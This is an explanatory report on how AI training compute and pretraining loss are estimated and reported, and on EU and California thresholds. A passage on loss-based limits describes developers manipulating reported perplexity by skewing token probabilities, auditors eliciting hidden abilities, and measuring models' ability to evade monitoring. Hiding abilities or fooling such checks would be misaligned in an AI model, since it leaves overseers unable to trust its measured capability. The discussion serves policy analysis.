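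Epoch AI's staff assign the labels by judging the evidence. An entry is "confident" if a technical report gives the number of chips and days of training, and "likely" if the evidence is a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast. If only the utilisation is unknown, Epoch AI still expects the entry to be "confident", because utilisation for language models is typically between 30% and 50%. This can fail, as with Llama 3.2 1B, whose chip hours and token count agree only at a utilisation of about 5%. A chip-based estimate that assumed 30% to 50% would be six to ten times the estimate from its token count.

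Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. The recorded value is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, the band for speculative estimates puts GPT-4's training compute between 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Llama 2 70B's, and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released over two years later. However, Epoch AI labels the same value "low-precision" in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where that label is one step better than "speculative".

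The choice of label affects the estimated probability that GPT-4 exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that probability is 64% with a factor-of-31 band, 70% with a factor-of-10 band, and 87% with a factor-of-3 band.

### What the bands mean for a trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times. An error in one model's compute can be converted into years of growth:

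**Years = log(error factor) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

| Error in one entry | Years, if compute grows 4× a year | Years, at 5× | Years, at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Factor of 31 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

A single speculative entry therefore can't show whether a developer is ahead of the trend or two years behind it. A line through many entries is much more reliable, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the slope is

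**Standard error = σ ÷ (√n × spread of dates)**

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of models, and the spread is the standard deviation of their release dates.

Suppose that 60 models came out at even intervals over six years, and that each has a factor-of-10 band. Then σ is 0.61 orders of magnitude, the spread of dates is 1.73 years, and the standard error of the growth rate is 0.045 orders of magnitude per year. If compute really grew fivefold each year, the fitted growth rate would fall between 4.2 and 5.9 in 90% of cases. The slope is accurate enough for most forecasts, even though the individual estimates are poor.

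Errors that all the entries share don't cancel. If Epoch AI had counted every model at half its true compute, the trend line would be too low but would have the right slope. An error that grows over time also changes the slope. Suppose post-training rose from almost nothing to half of all training compute over the six years, and nobody counted it. The true growth rate would then be 5.6 times a year instead of 5. If the whole rise came in the last two years, true growth in those years would be about 7 times a year. Adding more models to the chart would not reveal this, because all the recent ones would have the same omission.

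Some errors in the database are linked in other ways. A faulty benchmark curve would shift every estimate that Epoch AI derived from it. Estimates can also depend on one another. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 10²⁵ FLOP because Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, which the developer had reported as using 10²⁵ FLOP.

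Missing entries can also distort a trend. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years, but it thinks actual growth was probably faster, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped publishing parameter counts for several of their largest models.

Some evidence suggests that the compute trend leaves out something important. In April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The faster rise could mean the trend omits a growing amount of post-training compute, or that each operation now contributes more. It could also reflect the extra computation that reasoning models use per answer.

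### Testing whether compute predicts benchmark scores

A researcher who wants to know how well compute predicts benchmark scores has to remove every entry whose compute Epoch AI inferred from such scores. For example, if a model scores 70% and the fitted curve reaches 70% at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI records 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the model's training compute. On a later chart of scores against compute, the model will lie on or near that curve regardless of how much compute its developer actually used. Enough of these points would make compute seem to predict scores very closely even if the real relationship were loose. Epoch AI warns users about this and provides a column for the estimation method so that they can filter out these entries.

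Studies of efficiency have the same problem. If a developer reached the same score with a tenth of the compute, a compute figure inferred from that score would not show the reduction. For this reason, Epoch AI did not infer a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was newer than the other models it had estimated this way and so probably used less compute than its scores would suggest.

### How a counting convention changed a forecast

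Scaling equations can also change a forecast, depending on how researchers counted. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size for a given compute budget grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found a power of about 0.5 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and tokens grew as fast as parameters.

The two rules lead to very different plans for the same compute budget. Llama 3.1 405B took about 121 times as much compute as GPT-3. Scaling up from GPT-3 to that budget with the exponent of 0.73 would give a model with 5.8 trillion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens at the same budget. Meta used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which is much closer to the second plan.

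Forecasts of when developers will run short of text depend on the same exponent. If compute grows fivefold a year, the exponent of 0.73 implies that the optimal number of tokens grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, or tenfold in 5.3 years. With an exponent of 0.5, it grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, or tenfold in 2.9 years.

Much of the disagreement comes from the embedding table, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of both parameters and compute. In a standard model whose depth grows in proportion to its width, the parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width, but the embedding table grows only as the width itself. The table therefore dominates a very small model. Suppose that the best number of tokens is proportional to all the parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. In a tiny model, both then grow roughly as the width, while compute without the table grows as

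width³ × width = width⁴.

The parameters outside the table grow as width³, and so in proportion to this compute to the power ¾. In a large model the table hardly matters, and the power returns to ½. A researcher who left out the table and studied mostly small models would find a power that was too high for large ones.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) tested this explanation by using Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation to simulate the earlier study. When they left out embeddings and used the same range of small models, they got a power close to 0.73. They concluded that the omission of embeddings and the small scale of the experiments together mainly caused the discrepancy.

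In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' result, then corrected the method in steps. Counting the computation in the final layer closed part of the gap with Hoffmann and colleagues' results. The rest of the gap came from a warm-up (the initial period when training steps gradually increase in size) that was too long for small models, and from optimiser settings that did not suit every model size. With all three corrections, the results agreed with those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

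Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters are counted, whereas Porian and colleagues found that training choices mattered as well. The second account has stronger experimental support, since Pearce and Song's main argument assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation holds for models far smaller than those it was fitted to. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, while Porian and colleagues would add only the final layer. The two counts differ little for models that use one embedding table for both input and output.

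### Estimates for the largest models

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table sorts them by the main evidence behind each estimate.

| Main evidence | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's compute figure | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and dataset size | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4 |
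| Cost | 2 | Mistral Large |
| Benchmark scores | 7 | GPT-4o |
| Benchmark scores combined with other evidence | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Comparison with other models | 3 | Claude Opus 4 |
| No numerical estimate | 8 | o3 |

The count of one direct report slightly understates disclosure, since Meta also published a total for Llama 3.1 405B. Still, about three-quarters of the models have neither a developer's total nor an estimate from parameters and data. Epoch AI included the last eight models because of their abilities and their developers' resources. It listed another 22 models that it thought were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it could not rule out that they had reached that level.

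Disclosure has not improved since. Stanford HAI used the February 2026 version of the database to compare American and Chinese models, but could not fully substantiate the comparison because recent American developers had not reported their compute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the institute's 2025 transparency index found the whole industry opaque about training compute.

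In a summary from the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.6 times as much, for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. An error of a factor of 3 in either estimate could erase that difference, so the two figures are weak evidence about whether growth has slowed.

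A newer model may also use less compute than an older one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models. A forecaster who extrapolated from that pattern would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's compute.

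### How many models will pass a threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. "Notable" models are those that advanced the state of the art or met another test of importance, such as wide use or a high training cost. Epoch AI first projected each year's largest training run from spending on chips, their speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed below this maximum much as it was between 2010 and 2024, and sampled from that distribution as many models as it expected that year.

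The middle forecast was about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In that forecast, the most expensive cluster of chips in 2030 would cost $200 billion. A conservative scenario with a $30 billion cluster gives 61 models, and an aggressive one with a $1 trillion cluster gives 528.

The date for the 2027 forecast is only a few weeks away, but the lack of disclosure makes the forecast hard to check. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are the only models on the mid-2025 list with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's range for Opus 4, 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶, extends below that threshold.

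Counting rules also affect the forecast. In the middle scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, so doubling every model's compute has about the same effect as moving the forecast forward by 5.4 months. That doubling would raise the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 from 30 to roughly 47. In the previous section's hypothetical project, the choice of accounting rules changed the total by more than a factor of two.

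The count also depends on what Epoch AI treats as one model. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because DeepSeek built both on the same pretraining run, but a regulator might count them separately. Coverage is weaker for smaller models. When Epoch AI made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP. Only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate, so a forecast for that lower threshold could be too low by a factor of four or more.

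Growth in training compute may slow before 2030. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has risen 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up for this by using more chips.

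### What a FLOP buys

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a given compute figure corresponds to a different level of ability each year. Epoch AI cites estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that put the rate at roughly 3 to 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

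Other recent results fall well outside that range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year at a fixed model size and amount of data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The table shows how much compute a developer would need at each rate to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later. It also includes the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), the standard one for earlier years.

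| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, lower figure | All training, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3.9 × 10²² |
| MIRI, upper figure | All training, 2023–2025 | 60× | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The MIRI analysis includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. It also uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Selecting for low compute favours models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. It may also favour models trained on the outputs of a larger one, whose training compute isn't included in their totals. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency could therefore come from uncounted compute.

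Even the older estimate is hard to explain with known innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from Ho and colleagues' finding that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the lost efficiency. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, the gains come to less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

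Larger experiments explained much of the gap. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that some innovations save a larger share of compute as training runs grow, and that these innovations account for most of the gains of the past decade. If so, no single yearly rate applies to every developer. If efficiency tripled each year, a company could match a model at the EU threshold two years later with a ninth of the compute, staying below the threshold. But a rate measured on the largest training runs would overstate what a company could save on a run that small.

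## Prediction loss as a substitute measure: the OpenAI and Anthropic figures of 2026

As training methods improve, models just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it was not trained on. He also suggested common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. To support the proposal, he published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

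Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan, who was also first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

### How loss is calculated

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate its loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a researcher takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is

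(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 = 0.77.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is about 2.2 here. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity, as on OpenAI's chart.

Pachocki prefers this measure because prediction and compression are equivalent. A program can store a token in about one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and in about three bits if the probability was one eighth. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into less space. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression.

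### Why loss may seem better than compute

A FLOP total measures what a developer put into training, while loss measures part of the result. Two developers who each use 10²⁵ FLOP will get different losses if one has a better training method. Using loss also avoids several disputes over how to count compute, such as whether to include recomputation or how to treat 8-bit arithmetic. Repeating the training data many times raises the compute total, but it lowers the loss on new text only if the model learns something general from the repeats.

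Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, shows how far the two measures can diverge. It has about 17 billion active parameters, so by the 6PD rule each training token takes more than five times as much compute as in Llama 3.2 3B. But when Taylor and McCoy tested open models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Scout predicted the text less well, with a perplexity of 8.8 compared with 8.1 for the smaller model. The result was almost the same when they used a 16-bit format for Scout's parameters instead of 8-bit.

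Anthropic's recent models suggest that training compute can also fail to reflect progress at the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The Claude totals could be higher under rules that include discarded branches or the training of teacher models.

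Loss is harder for outsiders to check than compute, though. To measure it, they need probabilities from the base model, the version before post-training, and companies with closed models rarely provide these. Before training starts, even the developer can only forecast the loss.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured its models' prediction loss on a fixed, held-out set of code from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

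METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, analysed the chart two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the recent rate.

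The chart's two straight lines simplify an uneven decline in loss. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the recent fall in loss therefore came with the models after GPT-5.5, and the steep line depends on only a few of them.

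A change of tokenizer may also have distorted the earlier part of the chart. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart does not correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens (an illustrative figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token, a difference of about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Correcting for this would make the decline before 2026 steeper and the acceleration smaller.

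The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Newer models may also predict code better partly because their developers trained them on more code. This improvement would be real, but it would be weaker evidence about their other abilities.

Cotra and colleagues also discuss what other data would help interpret the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. If the recent models took far more compute than earlier ones, scale could explain most of the faster fall, but if they took about as much, better methods or data would be the more likely cause. OpenAI's chart plots loss only against dates, so readers can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

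### From loss per token to bits per byte

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. One that produces more tokens from the same text spreads the total error over more predictions, so each one looks easier. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect:

**Bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)**

The factor 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the loss into bits. Taylor and McCoy use a related method that restates every model's perplexity as if the model used Llama 3's tokenizer. In their measurements, this adjustment reverses the order of Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 3 27B, from Google. The last column uses an approximate test text size of 1.3 million bytes, which affects both models equally.

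| Model | Tokens in the test text | Perplexity per token | Loss per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 1.412 | 0.515 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 1.556 | 0.509 |

Mixtral's loss per token was 9% lower than Gemma's, but it used 11% more tokens for the same text, so its total loss was about 1% higher. A 9% difference in loss per token can therefore come entirely from the tokenizer. With one test set and a gap of only 1% in total loss, the result does not establish that Gemma is the better predictor.

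The effect matters for any common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's tokenizers produce many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than they are. Suppose that a tokenizer produced 1.35 times as many tokens as OpenAI's, the top of the range that Anthropic gave for its own change of tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7. A model that predicted OpenAI's code exactly as well as GPT-4o would then have a loss of

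0.904 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67,

which is already below the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment is easy and that they were not making a specific proposal, Davidmanheim reports.

The conversion works well for code, where nearly every character takes one byte. On multilingual text, the result would still depend on each language's byte premium.

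### Different test texts

Bits per byte can't correct for differences in the text. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared, not the levels, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. A company whose code contains many repeated patterns will get a lower loss than one whose code is more varied, even if both test the same model.

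Slopes are also only partly comparable. If a tokenizer split the same text into 1.35 times as many tokens, a fall in loss per token of 0.156 a year would appear as 0.116 for the same improvement in prediction. Comparing percentage changes removes this effect if each company keeps one tokenizer throughout. Differences in the text would still affect the comparison, since very predictable code leaves less room for improvement.

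Developers could all report loss on the same public test set, but they may already have trained on it. WikiText-2 comes from Wikipedia, which is in most training sets, so a low loss on it can partly reflect memorisation. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, avoided this by using text written after the training data of every tested model ended. The models' weights were public, so he could run them himself, except for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. For closed models, the developers or an auditor with access would have to run the test.

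### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of post-training. Kaplan compared losses with scores on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. The table lists the values oaoage reports for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

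GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. If so, the 15.5 points between them come from reinforcement learning and from the extra computation that o1 uses to reason before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

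Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's public Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, and outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's scores.

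Ivanov used the public index to estimate how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

**Capability score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date**

with the log-perplexity adjusted for the tokenizer. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Models of equal perplexity therefore improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that a test on code is unrepresentative.

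If the same held for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this result would carry over fully, because developers under such a limit would put more effort into post-training and inference compute. The estimate may also include abilities that open-weight developers gained by training on the outputs of stronger closed models. A limit that slowed the closed models would reduce that source of progress.

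### Loss as a limit

Pachocki names four difficulties with his proposal. Losses are hard to compare between companies. They are also detached from evaluations that a developer can act on, since one cannot tell from a loss of 0.75 whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Pretraining loss does not reflect advances made elsewhere in training. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is unclear how much a further fall of 0.01 would mean.

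Kaplan shares the concern about post-training. He adds that developers can move the figure by changing the training set-up or the test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous than further pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan's reply also raises the possibility that companies could use the time spent below the limit to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other companies.

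The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, judges the proposal good but weaker than the alternatives. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think comparing perplexity between companies would be fairly easy, because a third party could build a shared test set. They worry more about deliberate manipulation. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

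A subtler version could work as well. If a developer trained a model to give one token in a thousand a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, these tokens alone would add

0.001 × 100 = 0.1

to the average loss. A model that would otherwise have a loss of 0.70 would report 0.80. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability that the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch crude manipulation, but some cases would be disputable, such as a new tokenizer or training to predict several tokens at once.

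They also warn of an overhang, meaning a stock of better methods that companies have discovered but not yet used. If a company broke the limit, or if regulators relaxed it, capabilities could jump. Another company could steal the methods and use them sooner. Post-training alone might even turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

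Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary slowdown would gain time and companies could improve the standard later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute, which would again require agreement on which operations to count.

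## What the law makes developers report, and what a common form would add

A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must send the European Commission its compute total and explain how it estimated it. The notice need not break the total down by training stage or state how many tokens the model processed. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's law also has a compute threshold but doesn't require developers to report their compute.

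### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Computation that counts | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exemptions | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
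| EU guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | Compute used for the modification | The same duties as the original developer, mostly limited to the modification |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for companies with revenue above $500 million |

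Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, and it also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. That threshold goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The EU and California thresholds differ in what they count as well as in size. SB 53 does not mention the generation of synthetic data, so under its wording the hypothetical project used earlier to compare the three rulebooks would come to about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, against 9.5 × 10²⁴ under the Commission's rules. California also counts integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. On a literal reading of the Act, a developer that did its matrix multiplication in 8-bit integers would have very few operations to report, although its chips would have done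 much the same work as in floating point.

Both EU thresholds appear to have stayed the same since enforcement began, despite pressure to change the higher one. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. The summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists postponed deadlines, a new ban on apps that undress people in images, and other changes, but no change to the compute thresholds. The Commission can adjust the higher threshold, 10²⁵,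 through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. It can change the lower one, 10²³, more easily by revising its guidelines.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies further train models that others developed. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data uses more compute on a larger model.

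If the company neither knows the original model's training compute nor can estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. A third of DeepSeek-V3's 6PD result is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company that trained the model further with 5 × 10²³ would be well under the limit. If DeepSeek had kept the model's parameter and token counts secret, the limit could have been 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same company would have used fifteen times that amount.

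The fallback limit is lower than a third of the true figure for any original model above its own threshold. When a developer withholds that figure, the rule therefore becomes stricter for the company that modifies the model, while the developer loses nothing.

The Commission applies a different rule to further training by the original developer. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run and treats everything the developer later builds on that run as part of the same model, even after release. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would seem to be one model on this reading, with one cumulative compute total. A developer whose model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP has to keep counting, because later reinforcement learning can take the total over the threshold.

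### What each EU document contains

The notification is the only one of the EU's documents designed around compute. A developer has to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The notice should give the total in FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method and any approximations.

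An amount given to two significant figures can look more precise than the rules require. The European Commission gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ as an example, but the rules permit a 30% error, so the true amount could be from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

If a developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, the Commission strongly advises it to send further details, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the expected context length (the longest passage the model can handle). These are most of the inputs needed to recalculate the total, but the advice applies only to developers who contest their classification.

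Developers have a separate duty to produce technical documentation, which starts at the lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this, with fields for the total number of parameters, the size of the training data and its unit, and the amount of computation and how it was measured. Developers must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary has three bands for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

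| | Notification | Model Documentation Form | Documents for companies using the model | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Total, two significant figures | Total | Not required | Not required |
| Counting method | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Tokens | Number of training examples, advised if the developer contests its classification | Size of the data, with its unit | Type, origin and selection of the data | One of three bands |
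| Tokens seen or unique | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Languages | Not required | General description | No shares required | General description |
| Repetition | Not required | No separate field | Not required | No separate field |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Those companies | Everyone |

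The widest band in the public summary covers a ten-thousandfold range, so it includes both GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B, with up to 9 trillion. The Documentation Form does not specify which tokens to count, so the developer of Model G could correctly enter either 61 billion or 10 trillion. The form's size field records total parameters, so using DeepSeek-V3's entry in the 6PD rule would overstate its training compute eighteenfold.

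Companies that modify a model need the original's compute to apply the one-third rule, but the documents they are entitled to don't have to include it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that the figure goes to the AI Office and that developers submit their notifications through EU SEND, which keeps them confidential. A modifier that can't estimate the original's compute therefore has to use the fallback limit, even when the Commission has the true figure.

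Developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk category are exempt from the technical documentation but must still publish the training summary. The European Commission acknowledges that releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave out training-data information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they disclose and justify the gap.

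A technical standard could define the fields more exactly. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its researchers keep up to date. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, but only a formal standard would give developers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

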